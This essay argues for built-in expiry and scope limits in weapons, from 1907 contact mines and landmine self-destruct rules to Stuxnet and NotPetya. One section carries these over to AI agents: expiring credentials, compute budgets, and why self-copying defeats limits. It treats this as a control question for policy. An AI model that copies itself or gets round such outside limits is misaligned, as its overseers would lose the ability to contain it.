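The navy's list and the others were probably incomplete. Hansard (1907) records that Lloyd George, the British trade minister, knew of two British losses, while the American list has four. Neither government was well placed to count fishing boats. *The Peace Conference* (The Press, 1907) reports China's statement that hundreds of its fishermen and sailors had died. A speaker told the House of Lords that ships in some places had to stop at nightfall and wait for daylight (Hansard, 1905).

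China was neutral in the war but had to deal with the mines. Rockhill, the American minister in Peking, forwarded a note from the Chinese government on its efforts to capture and destroy them.

The Secretary of State's letter of October 1906 contains most of the case for built-in limits. He accepted mines as a legitimate weapon, but only "under conditions of reasonable control", both in the area they endanger and in how long they stay dangerous. He argued that compensation from the country that laid the mine would not work, because nobody can tell whose mine sank a particular ship. He wrote that the "belligerent's remedy and duty is obviously to improve his contact mine."

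The United States had an interest in this answer. Its navy relied on mines as a cheap way to defend harbours, and it advised against any agreement to ban them. It admitted that one of its own mines would be dangerous if it broke loose, but thought the mine would not be difficult to alter. The United States could therefore comply with a rule requiring better mines without much difficulty.

### What the Hague Convention required

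The second Hague Peace Conference met in 1907 and adopted *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907; University of Minnesota Human Rights Library). An automatic contact mine explodes when a ship touches it, without anyone ashore pressing a switch. The states declared in the preamble that it was "impossible to forbid" such mines for the time being, so they regulated them. Article 1 forbids:

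- unanchored mines, unless they go dead within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them;
- anchored mines that do not become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings;
- torpedoes that do not become harmless when they have missed their mark.

Each rule ties the limit to a different event, and a designer can meet each one with a device that needs no message from the user. A drifting mine must become harmless within a set time after the user loses control of it, so it could have a plug that dissolves in seawater and floods the mine. An anchored mine must become harmless when its chain breaks. The pull of the chain can hold a switch closed, so that the mine is disarmed when the chain goes slack. A torpedo must become harmless after it misses, so it can be made to sink when it runs out of power.

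Britain, with China's support, had proposed abolishing floating mines altogether, and The Spectator (1907) reports that Russia and Japan also wanted to prohibit them. The US Navy had argued beforehand that a vague phrase such as "a limited time" would leave too much room for disagreement. It preferred a complete ban on unanchored mines, and thought that any permitted time should not exceed the run of an ordinary torpedo. The one-hour rule was more precise than "a limited time", but it allowed much longer than a torpedo's run.

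Article 1 sets no time limit for an anchored mine that stays on its chain. The Convention relies instead on the people who laid the mine. They must take "every possible precaution" for peaceful shipping, do their utmost to make their mines harmless within a limited time, and announce the danger zones if they stop watching them, though they may delay the announcement until "military exigencies permit". When the war ends, each state must do its utmost to remove its own mines and must tell its former enemy where it laid any off the enemy's coast. The ICRC's 1956 draft combined similar duties, such as providing charts, with a built-in limit in the form of safety devices.

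States had several ways around the rules. Article 2 forbade laying mines off an enemy's coast with the "sole object" of intercepting merchant ships, so a navy could avoid the ban by claiming a second one. Under Article 6, states that did not own suitable mines promised to convert their old ones "as soon as possible", with no deadline. The Convention was to run for only seven years at first, then continue for any state that did not withdraw.

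The biggest loophole was Article 7, which says the Convention applies only if every belligerent is a party to it, so one state outside it can release all the others. Verdragenbank's *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines*, the Dutch government's treaty record, shows that Bulgaria signed but lists no ratification. Bulgaria entered the First World War in 1915. Russia, which had been at war since 1914, had not signed.

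States still argued as though the standard mattered. *The Use of Submarine Mines* (1915) reprints a British Admiralty statement from August 1914 accusing Germany of scattering mines that "do not become harmless after a certain number of hours". If the mines were anchored, this was a poor reading of the Convention, because the one-hour limit applies only to unanchored mines. Sir Ernest Satow, the British delegate at The Hague, had warned of a larger problem, that letting belligerents lay mines wherever they were fighting would allow them "to strew the high seas with mines". Article 1 hardly limits where a navy may lay mines, because it deals with what happens to them after they escape.

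### The torpedo that sank the *Tang*

The American submarine *Tang* shows why a designer must choose the right limit as well as include one. On the night of 24 October 1944, it was on the surface off the Chinese coast, attacking a Japanese transport it had already damaged. It had two torpedoes left, which the crew had just spent about an hour checking. The US Navy's war damage report, *U.S.S. Tang (SS-306)*, says the steering mechanism was moving freely.

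One torpedo ran straight at the transport. The other, the last on board, curved sharply left and circled back. The captain called for emergency speed and tried to swing clear, but the torpedo hit the submarine near the stern about 20 seconds after the crew fired it. The Navy Department Library's *Tang (SS 306)* lists 87 men on board, of whom nine survived.

The torpedo had a built-in safety limit. A small propeller armed the warhead only after the torpedo had moved through the water for a set distance, normally about 200 yards or 12 seconds of travel. This delay protected the submarine from an explosion right beside it, but the torpedo came back roughly eight seconds after that protection had ended.

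A shorter running time would not have saved the *Tang* either. The transport was about 900 yards away, and the torpedo needed about 55 seconds to reach it at the torpedo's rated speed of 29 knots. Any time limit that allowed the torpedo to reach its target would also have allowed it to return to the submarine. A longer arming delay might have worked that night, but it would have made the torpedo useless at very short range, and another torpedo might have turned in a wider circle and armed before it came back.

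The torpedo had no limit on its direction. According to the damage report, the navy was developing a device to prevent circular runs, and another submarine, the *Tullibee*, had probably sunk in the same way seven months earlier. This supports the case for built-in limits, since engineers could respond to the failure without giving up torpedoes. But designers can only build in limits against failures that somebody has thought of, and in this case the engineers responded after two submarines had sunk.

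### How a mine expires on land

In 1996, states applied the same approach to land mines, with much more exact numbers, in Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. When aircraft, artillery or rockets scatter anti-personnel mines from a distance, an army cannot easily mark the position of each one, so the Protocol requires two mechanisms in every such mine.

Self-destruction blows the mine up after a set time. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Self-deactivation is a backup that leaves the mine unable to work, for instance because the battery it needs to fire has run down. With both mechanisms, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

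The table applies these limits to 10,000 mines and compares them with ordinary mines that never fail, assuming that nobody steps on or clears any of them.

| Time since laying | Ordinary mines still working | Mines that just meet the standard |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| After 30 days | 10,000 | up to 1,000 |
| After 120 days | 10,000 | up to 10 |
| After 20 years | 10,000 | up to 10 |

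One way to measure the danger is to count mine-days, each of which is one working mine in the ground for one day. Over 20 years, the ordinary mines add up to 73 million mine-days. The mines that only just meet the standard add up to at most 300,000 in the first 30 days, 90,000 in the next 90 days, and about 72,000 from the last ten mines over the remaining years. The total is about 460,000, less than one per cent of the figure for ordinary mines. This reduction is the best argument for built-in limits, and it doesn't require perfect engineering.

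The figures depend on the two mechanisms failing separately. If 10 per cent of mines fail to self-destruct, the backup may fail in only one per cent of those, since 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. But a single manufacturing fault might stop both from working. If a fraction c of mines has such a fault, and the rest behave as designed, the fraction still working is

c + (1 − c) × 0.001

If c is only 0.5 per cent, about 60 of the 10,000 mines would still work after 120 days, six times the permitted number. A battery is a good backup partly because it runs down whether or not the timer works. Figures for how often real mines have failed have to come from tests and clearance records, not from this calculation.

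The Protocol leaves large gaps. Mines that soldiers lay by hand need the same two mechanisms only outside areas that the army marks, fences and guards. Scattered mines meant for vehicles must have similar mechanisms only "to the extent feasible". States could also postpone compliance with the anti-personnel standard for up to nine years after the Protocol came into force, whereas Article 6 of the Hague Convention set no end date for the delay it allowed.

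### Why the Ottawa Convention rejected timers

Many governments and campaigners thought the 1996 standard far too weak, and in December 1997 states began signing a complete ban in Ottawa. Members of the Ottawa Convention promise never to use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, which it defines as mines designed to explode when a person touches or comes near them. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land under their control within ten, though they may ask for more time to clear it. The convention lets them keep a few mines for training deminers, but it makes no exception for mines that destroy themselves.

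A timer does not help a mine distinguish a soldier from a child. In the calculation above, about two thirds of the remaining danger comes in the first 30 days, when all the mines may be working as designed. Supporters of the ban consider the danger during that month unacceptable in itself.

The 120-day limit prevents most of the deaths, but it may do much less to prevent the poverty that mines cause by keeping farmers off their land. If 1,000 of 10,000 mines fail to self-destruct and 990 of those later go dead, a deminer still has 1,000 mines to find. A dead mine still contains explosive and looks like a live one from the outside, so the deminer has to treat every one as dangerous. A sensible farmer will stay out of the field until the work is finished.

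Rich armies could afford mines with electronic timers, while poorer ones held large stocks of cheap mines that lasted for decades. Politically, a treaty that outlawed only the cheap mines would have seemed to favor rich countries. It would also have been harder to enforce, because an observer who found a minefield would have had to establish whether the mines had timers before accusing anyone.

The 2026 edition of *Landmine Monitor*, the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, recorded 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and unexploded ordnance in 2025, the highest number since 2020. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026), a Norwegian report, gives at least 1,955 killed and 4,930 injured. About 84 per cent of the casualties were civilians, and half of those civilians were children, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high*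 (2026). At least 65 states and other areas have confirmed or suspected contamination, and the amount of land cleared or declared safe fell in 2025, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) by Mines Advisory Group, a charity that clears mines. Common Dreams reports that the annual reports recorded 165,724 casualties between 1999, when the Ottawa Convention came into force, and the end of 2024.

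These figures are often cited in support of the ban, but they also support built-in limits. They include improvised mines and unexploded shells, and don't separate mines with timers from mines without them. Most of the old mines in the ground have no timer, so the totals mainly show the effects of weapons with no limit on how long they stay active.

The two countries with the most casualties illustrate the difference. Syria recorded 1,602 in 2025, over 50 per cent more than in 2024, as civilians returned home after the Assad government fell. Working timers would have prevented many of those injuries, at least the ones that old mines caused. Myanmar, where both sides in the civil war are still laying mines, recorded 1,891, the most of any country. A timer would help less there, because new mines keep replacing those that expire. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) also attributes part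 of the worldwide total to new use, production and acquisition.

### The American defence of "smart" mines

The United States refused to sign the Ottawa Convention. In the final negotiations in September 1997, the Clinton administration sought an exception for South Korea, where mines helped defend the border with the North, and another for anti-personnel mines that American forces scattered together with anti-tank mines. Other states would not accept these terms.

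American officials argued that soldiers on foot can quickly clear a path through anti-tank mines unless anti-personnel mines slow them down. The American scattered mines could be set to destroy themselves after four hours, 48 hours or 15 days, and their batteries would later run down. The army had its own reason to want these limits, since its troops might need to cross the same ground a few days later.

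The Bush administration developed the argument in 2004. It distinguished persistent mines, which stay dangerous indefinitely, from those that expire, and promised that after 2010 the United States would use no persistent mines against people or vehicles. The Ottawa Convention, by contrast, bans an anti-personnel mine that stops working after four hours but permits an anti-vehicle mine that may blow up a bus 30 years later. If the main harm comes from weapons that outlast their wars, the American rule addressed it more directly.

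That is a good objection to where the Convention draws its line, but it is a weaker answer to supporters' worry about the first four hours. The objection also assumes that armies will use mines as their designers expect and will record where they scattered them. Later American presidents changed the policy several times. In 2024 the United States agreed to give Ukraine anti-personnel mines that stop working when their batteries die, even though Ukraine belonged to the Ottawa Convention. By late 2026 the Convention bound 162 states, although five countries on or near Russia's border had left it.

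### Translating the limits to AI agents

Each of these mechanisms has a rough counterpart in software. An agent can only affect a computer it can reach, and reaching one normally requires permission, somewhere to run and a network connection. A designer can restrict all three in advance.

| Limit on a mine or torpedo | Counterpart for an AI agent | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| An anchored mine goes dead when its chain breaks | The agent's credentials (its passwords or digital keys) expire unless a person renews them | Harm before they expire |
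| A torpedo runs out of power | The agent gets a fixed budget of running time and computing | Harm within the budget |
| A navy announces the danger zone | The agent can connect only to listed machines | Harm to machines on the list, and through them to others |
| A mine cannot lay more mines | The agent cannot copy itself | Harm by the one agent |

Expiring credentials are the closest match to the Hague rule on anchored mines. If contact with the user ends, nobody renews the credentials and the agent loses its access, much as a mine is disarmed by a switch that is released when its mooring chain breaks. An off switch, by contrast, works only if the user's command gets through. Expiring credentials work only if the agent has no other way in, such as a password it has found.

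A budget helps only if it runs out before the agent can do serious damage. An agent that can erase a hospital's records in its first minute is not much safer if it stops after an hour. In that case the limit on machines matters more, just as the *Tang* needed a limit on its torpedo's direction rather than on its running time.

Whether the agent can copy itself matters more than anything else on the list, because copying can defeat the other limits. Suppose an agent makes r copies an hour on average, and each copy stops T hours after it starts. Each copy then makes an average of R = rT more. If an agent makes one copy every two hours, a one-hour limit gives an R of 0.5, and the average outbreak totals two agents, including the first. A three-hour limit gives an R of 1.5, and the outbreak can grow without end even though every copy stops on schedule.

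Giving all the copies the same expiry date fixes part of this problem. If they all stop 24 hours after the first one started, the outbreak lasts a day at most, but it can still reach many machines in that time. In the simplest model, with no shortage of machines and no defenders, the average number of agents after t hours is e^(rt), where r is the average number of copies each agent makes per hour. At one copy every two hours, there would be about 160,000 agents by the end of the day. A designer could also cap the total number of copies, but the copies would need a reliable way to keep a shared count. Forbidding self-copying is simpler, and it reduces R to 0.

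The limit's location also matters. A mine's battery runs down whatever the rest of the mine does. But an instruction to stop after an hour works only if the agent follows it, and a timer in a file the agent can edit is little better. Limits outside the agent are more reliable. For example, another computer can refuse the agent's expired credentials, or a cloud company can cut off its computing. These limits are weaker for open-weight models, which are AI models that anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, because the person running the model decides which outside limits to apply.

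Some effects would also outlast an agent that expired properly. Deleted data stays deleted, and an account the agent opened on somebody's network may remain open. Much like a deminer, a network owner who finds a silent copy of an agent cannot easily tell whether it has expired or is waiting, and has to clean every machine it might have reached.

### Who proposes such limits

Computer scientists had the idea of built-in limits long before AI agents. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder argued that every program should have only the privileges it needs for its job. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), Shavit, Agarwal, Brundage and colleagues at OpenAI similarly recommended restricting what an AI agent may do and making sure people can interrupt it. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists,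 including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Their proposal covers self-copying in peacetime as well as in war.

Military proposals focus on limiting time and place. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, reissued in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to finish their attacks within a period and area that match the commander's intentions. If they cannot, they must break off or get human input before continuing. Running out of time is a reason to stop, much as it was under the Hague Convention. But the directive exempts cyber capabilities, so it would not cover an agent that attacks computer networks.

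The UN talks on autonomous weapons have produced similar language. In their 2023 report, the government experts who meet in Geneva said that states must, when necessary, limit a system's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation. Draft articles that Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted that year list self-destruction, self-deactivation and self-neutralisation among the possible safeguards. The ICRC's proposed treaty also includes such mechanisms for the autonomous weapons it would permit.

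None of these texts gives a number comparable to the one hour set in 1907 or the one in 1,000 set in 1996. There are good reasons to be cautious about setting one, since an hour means something different for a slow surveillance drone than for software that can contact thousands of machines a minute. Without a number, however, a state can comply by including almost any timer. The US Navy made the same complaint in 1906 about the phrase "a limited time".

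Negotiators could base the number on what the weapon can do before it expires. For an agent, they might set a time limit and a maximum number of machines reached or changes made. A tester could then release the agent on a closed network many times and count how often it exceeded the maximum. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it does so in fewer than one run in 1,000, the tester would need about 3,000 independent runs without a failure. That is practical for software that runs quickly, but the result applies only to networks like the one in the test.

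Armies wanted mines to expire partly because their own troops might have to cross the same ground. A state that plans to hide an agent in an enemy's network for months wants the agent to keep running, and a criminal may have no reason to include a limit. A rule requiring built-in limits would therefore work best on users who already fear that their agent might reach their own systems.

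## The case for judging each use, argued from Stuxnet and NotPetya

The computer worm Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, had both a time limit and a restriction on what it could harm. It infected about 100,000 computers, but its payload acted only on machinery that matched the plant's. NotPetya, a worm that attackers released in Ukraine in 2017, had no such restriction on its targets and did about $10 billion of damage worldwide. Lawyers and officials who prefer to judge each use think a ban on self-spreading software would be wrong to treat the two alike.

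Supporters of judging each use accept that the law forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, but they think very few weapons are. An armed force can use almost any other weapon lawfully in one place and unlawfully in another. The rules on distinction and proportionality already bind attackers, whether they use a rifle or a program. On this view, a ban on autonomous weapons would add little protection against attacks that are already unlawful, and it would prohibit some attacks that are safer for civilians than the alternatives.

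### Wood's bomb and drone

Nathan Wood's *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026) argues that critics of autonomous weapons misunderstand the principle of distinction. Wood, who studies military ethics at Hamburg University of Technology, sees distinction as a duty of the people who attack, so the law doesn't require a weapon such as a rifle to tell a soldier from a civilian.

Wood asks the reader to imagine an enemy command centre in a city. Five to ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries, work there among the soldiers, and a few dozen more work in the office building next door. He supposes that the centre is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which would kill everyone in the centre, or send in a small armed drone that recognises uniforms reliably and weapons less reliably. The drone would probably shoot three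 to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol.

Wood rejects the objection that only the drone violates distinction. The objection is that the drone picks out a civilian and shoots, whereas the bomb kills civilians who happen to be near a target. Wood replies that the attacker directs both weapons at the same command centre and knows in both cases that civilians will die. In his view, the drone does not act in the legal sense. It carries out a process that a person started, so any violation must lie in that person's decision. If a weapon were unlawful because it was bad at telling civilians from soldiers, the bomb would be worse, since it cannot tell them apart at all. Attackers must also take feasible steps to minimise civilian harm, so Wood concludes that the law would normally require this attacker to choose the drone.

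The example shows that a weapon can make predictable mistakes and still be the lawful choice. But it works partly because the building limits the number of victims, and a worm has no comparable limit. Even if the drone shot everybody inside the building, it would kill no more civilians than the bomb.

Wood allows for this, warning that an autonomous weapon without limits on time and area could put large areas at grave risk. He thinks a weapon should be judged by whether it is predictable enough for a particular mission. In a note, he also sets aside a narrower class of weapons that learn and so become unpredictable to their users. His is therefore a good argument against banning all weapons that select their own targets, which include missile defences that navies have used for decades. It does not rule out a ban on weapons that spread without limit or change their behaviour as they operate.

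### The American directive

American policy takes much the same approach. The Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets guidelines meant to make failures less likely and less harmful. Commanders and operators must use the weapons with appropriate care and obey the law of war, treaties, safety rules and their rules of engagement, according to Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

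The department expects some of these weapons to fail. The 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, lists human error, coding errors and enemy cyber attacks among the possible causes. Officials rely on testing to find such faults and on commanders to judge where the remaining risk is acceptable.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, by the Washington research institute CSIS. One of the memorandum's aims is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing or restricted commanders' use of their own judgement. Hegseth then proposed an Autonomous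 Warfare Command, and two months later an internal memo set deadlines for firming up the plan, as Vincent reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

Gallego's concern about testing is particularly important for anyone who wants to judge each use. A commander can decide whether a weapon is predictable enough for a mission only if somebody has measured how it behaves. A government that permits a weapon case by case therefore needs many such measurements, which it would not need if it banned the weapon.

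The directive exempts cyber capabilities, and the vocabulary for AI agents in war is confused. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says people routinely confuse autonomous weapons with the newer idea of "agentic warfare", and calls for tighter definitions.

### What Stuxnet was for and how far it went

Most analysts believe the United States and Israel built Stuxnet, although neither has acknowledged it. A Belarusian security company reported the worm in June 2010, about a year after the earliest known copy appeared. The American security company Symantec then spent months analyzing it.

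Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* concludes that the attackers wanted to reprogram industrial controllers, the small computers that run machinery, and to hide the changes from the operators. These controllers and the computers that program them are often not connected to the internet, so the attackers could not count on steering the worm once it reached them. They had to build in everything it needed for the sabotage beforehand. Symantec estimated that this might have taken five to ten core developers six months, and that they would have needed a copy of the target's equipment for testing.

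Symantec could say only that the target was probably in Iran. Analysts later identified it as Natanz, where centrifuges enrich uranium gas by spinning it at high speed. According to *Limiting Viral Spread* (Kaminska, Broeders and Cristiano, 2021), the payload needed a particular type of Siemens controller connected to a particular type of frequency converter, a device that sets the speed of a motor. The converter also had to be running between 807 and 1,210 hertz, the range that Natanz used for its centrifuges. The payload changed the speed of the machinery if all these conditions were met and otherwise did nothing.

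Iran removed about 1,000 centrifuges from Natanz at roughly the time Stuxnet would have reached them. In November 2010, Iran's nuclear chief said that Westerners had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites more than a year earlier, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* finds the timing consistent with his statement. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, since centrifuges also break down for other reasons.

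By 29 September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, with internet addresses in more than 155 countries. About 60 per cent were in Iran, and Indonesia and India had most of the rest. The true total was probably higher, because Symantec could count only computers that contacted the attackers' servers. From 22 August it saw no new infections in Iran, most likely because Iran had blocked connections to those servers.

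The attackers had put some limits on Stuxnet's spread. It had an expiry date, and it deleted itself from a USB stick after infecting three computers. Its other means of spreading worked only within local networks.

The cap of three did not limit the total number of infections, because each infected computer could pass the worm to new sticks. If every infected computer passed it to just one new stick, and every stick infected three more computers, the number of new infections would triple at each step and reach 59,049 at the tenth. That is a reproduction number (R) of three, and an outbreak grows when R is above 1.

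Each copy of Stuxnet also kept a record of the computers it had passed through, which allowed Symantec to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones, an average of 1,200 each. If R, the average number of computers that each infected computer goes on to infect, had stayed constant and the outbreak had died out by itself, R would have had to be about 0.999 to produce that average. More probably, R was above 1 for a while and then fell as owners updated their computers. In either case, the attackers had not kept R well below 1.

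The attackers probably could not have predicted how many computers Stuxnet would infect either. A single infection in March 2010 led to more than 8,000 others, or 69 per cent of those Symantec traced. In May the attackers infected the same organisation again with an almost identical version, which spread far less. Symantec suggests that the March infection may have started in a department with looser security, though it warns that it recovered only a small share of the copies. If this explanation is right, the scale of the outbreak depended heavily on which computer received the worm first.

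### Two accounts of the spread

Stuxnet was meant for one plant but ended up in 155 countries. In 2012 the journalist David Sanger, relying on unnamed officials, reported that a coding error had caused the spread. By his account, the worm moved from the plant to an engineer's computer. When the engineer later connected that computer to the internet, the worm did not detect that it had left Natanz and kept spreading. Some of the American officials blamed a change they thought the Israelis had made.

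In the other account, Stuxnet spread because of the route the attackers chose. Kaminska and colleagues describe two phases. First, a mole made several visits to Natanz to collect details of its systems, then carried the worm in on a USB stick. For a later version, the attackers infected five outside contractors, expecting one of them to carry the worm in. The worm also reached the contractors' other customers, probably through removable drives and shared networks.

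The contractor account is better supported. Symantec found that the infections it could trace began at five organisations with a presence in Iran, and that the worm spread from them through their links with partner organisations. If the worm started outside the plant, it could have spread without an error. Sanger's sources also had a reason to prefer an explanation that made the spread an accident, perhaps one caused by somebody else. Both accounts could still be partly true, since an error might have made the worm spread further from the contractors than its makers intended.

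Which explanation is right affects how a lawyer would judge the attack. If the spread came from a malfunction nobody could have foreseen, the attackers could say they had judged the weapon on the best information they had. If they deliberately infected companies that dealt with many others, they should have expected the worm to spread beyond its targets, whether or not they wanted it to. Kaminska and colleagues think the spread outside Natanz was very probably unintentional, but note that the attackers left the worm on computers they had not targeted when they could most likely have deleted it.

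### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, the day before Ukraine's Constitution Day, NotPetya began to wipe computers across the country. The attackers had hidden it in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian organisations commonly use to file taxes. The worm displayed a ransom demand, but victims could not have recovered their data by paying, because the worm had scrambled it irreversibly.

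Any foreign company with an office in Ukraine might have M.E.Doc on one of its machines, and the worm could travel from there through the company's internal network. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, lost 49,000 laptops and 3,500 servers, according to Kaminska and colleagues. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that Maersk rebuilt its network using the only surviving copy of some vital data, which was on a server in Ghana that a power cut had taken offline before the worm arrived.

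Greenberg put the losses at $870 million for the American drug company Merck, $400 million for FedEx through its subsidiary TNT Express, $384 million for the French building-materials company Saint-Gobain and up to $300 million for Maersk. The worm also spread back to Russia, where it hit the state oil company Rosneft. Greenberg cites a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in total damage. The four largest losses he lists come to about $2 billion, so most of that total is an estimate of other victims' losses.

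Britain and the United States blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018. Britain condemned the worm's "indiscriminate design", and the White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate".

The analysis by Kaminska and colleagues supports that description. Stuxnet checked for its target before its payload acted, while NotPetya had no way to tell its targets from other computers. NotPetya's attackers could have added such a check, because they were already using M.E.Doc to collect the registration number that identifies each organisation doing business in Ukraine, and so could know whose computers they had reached. Kaminska and colleagues take this as a sign that the attackers wanted the worm to spread widely.

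NotPetya is therefore good evidence for judging each use, because its makers could have aimed it and didn't. It is weaker evidence that existing law is enough, because someone has to apply that law to each use. Kaminska and colleagues point out that no state has formally said that NotPetya broke international law, let alone humanitarian law, even though Russia and Ukraine were already in an armed conflict. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks, but under ordinary laws on computer crime and fraud.

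### How the Tallinn experts would judge a worm

NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn (CCDCOE) invited a group of lawyers to work out how existing international law applies to cyber operations. The group published the Tallinn Manual in 2013 and a second edition in 2017. According to CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual* page, the work gives only its authors' views and does not bind NATO or any state.

The experts took the rule in Article 51(4) on weapons that nobody can aim, or whose effects nobody can limit, and applied it almost unchanged to cyber weapons. Their example of malware that would break the rule is a program that a state can aim at a military network but that will inevitably spread into civilian networks and do harm the attacker cannot control.

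This test requires harm. The experts thought that a program may spread uncontrollably without breaking the rule if its effects on civilians are harmless or merely annoying. Their example was malware like Stuxnet, which they did not consider indiscriminate by nature because it spreads widely through civilian computers but damages only particular enemy equipment. In the terms of the ICRC's 1956 draft, such a program has escaped its user's control but does not endanger civilians.

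They struggled to think of any cyber weapon that would always break the rule. Even a program that cannot tell one target from another might be lawful if an attacker puts it into a closed military network that it cannot escape. By this reasoning, NotPetya was not indiscriminate by nature, and the fault lay in releasing it through software that thousands of civilian organisations used.

Kaminska and colleagues dispute this distinction between design and use. They argue that nobody makes any further decisions about an automated worm after its launch, so its design already settles how it will behave and there is no separate use to judge. They want states to review the design of every such operation before launch, in peacetime as well as war. They would also treat damage from a careless coding error as a breach, whereas the Tallinn experts would excuse a malfunction that nobody could have foreseen.

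A worm's design settles most of what it will do, but the closed network shows that the user still makes one important choice, which is where to release it. The same program could be harmless to civilians in one network and disastrous in another, so a reviewer would need to examine both the program and the planned release.

The experts also disagreed about harm that might not happen. A minority thought that the less likely the harm, the less military advantage an attacker needs to justify it. The majority would count harm in full if the attacker expects it and ignore it if it is only speculative. Suppose a worm has a 10 per cent chance of wrecking 1,000 civilian computers. An attacker might count this as 100 wrecked computers under the minority's approach, but under the majority's would count either 1,000 or none, depending on whether a 10 per cent chance makes the harm expected or only speculative.

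This matters for weapons that spread, because a planner could dismiss a rare but enormous outbreak as speculative and so leave out what makes the weapon dangerous. In *Scenario 28*, for example, a training case from the CCDCOE in Tallinn, a state sees a "moderate likelihood" that its malware will spread beyond the target and disable a large number of civilian consoles in another country, and it goes ahead. The minority's approach seems better suited to such cases, because it at least requires the planner to quantify the risk.

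### Infection without damage

If an infected computer keeps working normally, it is not obvious that the infection has harmed anyone. The American oil company Chevron found Stuxnet in its systems but reported no damage. How the law treats such an infection depends partly on what counts as an "attack", because rules such as distinction and proportionality apply only to attacks. The *CyCon 2026 Series* (2026), from the Lieber Institute at the American military academy at West Point, describes a range of opinions, which the table applies to the two worms.

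| A cyber operation is an attack if it... | NotPetya on a wiped computer | Stuxnet on a computer outside Natanz |
|---|---|---|
| injures people or physically damages objects | Probably not | No |
| forces the owner to replace physical parts | Only if parts needed replacing | No |
| stops a system from working | Yes | No |
| corrupts or destroys data | Yes | Probably not |

These opinions all have some support among states and experts. Ukraine, which NotPetya hit first, recently endorsed a combination of the two narrowest, under which much of NotPetya's damage might not count. France takes a broader view. Kaminska and colleagues report that France considers an operation an attack if it stops a system from providing its service, even temporarily. On the French view, NotPetya was an attack on each company whose systems it disabled.

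This uncertainty weakens the claim that existing law covers such weapons. Many governments agree that humanitarian law applies to cyber operations but have not settled what it forbids, and the Lieber Institute notes that others refuse to discuss the question. In *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), the institute expects states to keep affirming that the law applies while avoiding the details.

None of the four opinions clearly makes Stuxnet an attack on Chevron. But an owner who finds a strange worm on a network does not know that it is harmless, so somebody has to investigate, remove it and check that nothing is left. Soon after the discovery, IT World Canada reported that customers had downloaded a free Siemens scanner 1,500 times within days, and that two German companies had found infections. The attackers paid for none of this work. Microsoft, Siemens and the security companies paid for much of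 it, and the owners of infected computers paid for the rest.

Stuxnet infected about 40,000 computers outside Iran. If cleaning each one cost $200, the total would be $8 million. That is trivial compared with the damage from NotPetya, and sabotaging a nuclear programme might well justify it. But the Tallinn experts would leave inconvenience out of the proportionality test entirely, and a planner who counts the harm to each computer as zero will get a total of zero whether the worm reaches a hundred computers or a hundred million. An attacker who destroyed an $8 million civilian warehouse would have to count that loss. Counting clean-up costs as well would be more consistent, even if they rarely changed the outcome.

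Other people can also reuse a worm's code. The condition in Stuxnet protected strangers from its payload, but anyone who obtained a copy could study its techniques and use them without the condition. For years afterwards, security companies found criminals exploiting one of the Windows flaws that Stuxnet had used. Stuxnet's creators were not entirely to blame for this, since Symantec found that other malware had used the flaw in 2008. Publicity also helped defenders, because Microsoft repaired it within weeks of the worm's discovery.

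NotPetya is a clearer case of reuse. It spread partly through EternalBlue, a tool that the US National Security Agency had reportedly developed and that an anonymous group published in April 2017. The worm WannaCry used the tool in May, and NotPetya did in June. However careful the agency had been in its own operations, it could not control how others used the tool.

Judging each use does not deal well with this problem. A lawyer reviewing a planned attack considers the harm expected from that attack. Harm that a criminal does two years later with copied code is hard to estimate and easy to dismiss as speculative. Yet someone who releases a self-spreading program gives a working copy to everyone whose computer it reaches, including people who know how to take it apart.

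### Conditions fixed in advance and decisions at run time

Stuxnet's makers set the condition for triggering its payload before they released it. They could test that condition on their own equipment, and a reviewer could have read the code and worked out what it would do on any given machine. An AI agent instead decides what to do after examining the network it has reached, so there may be no line in its program that a reviewer could identify as protecting a hospital.

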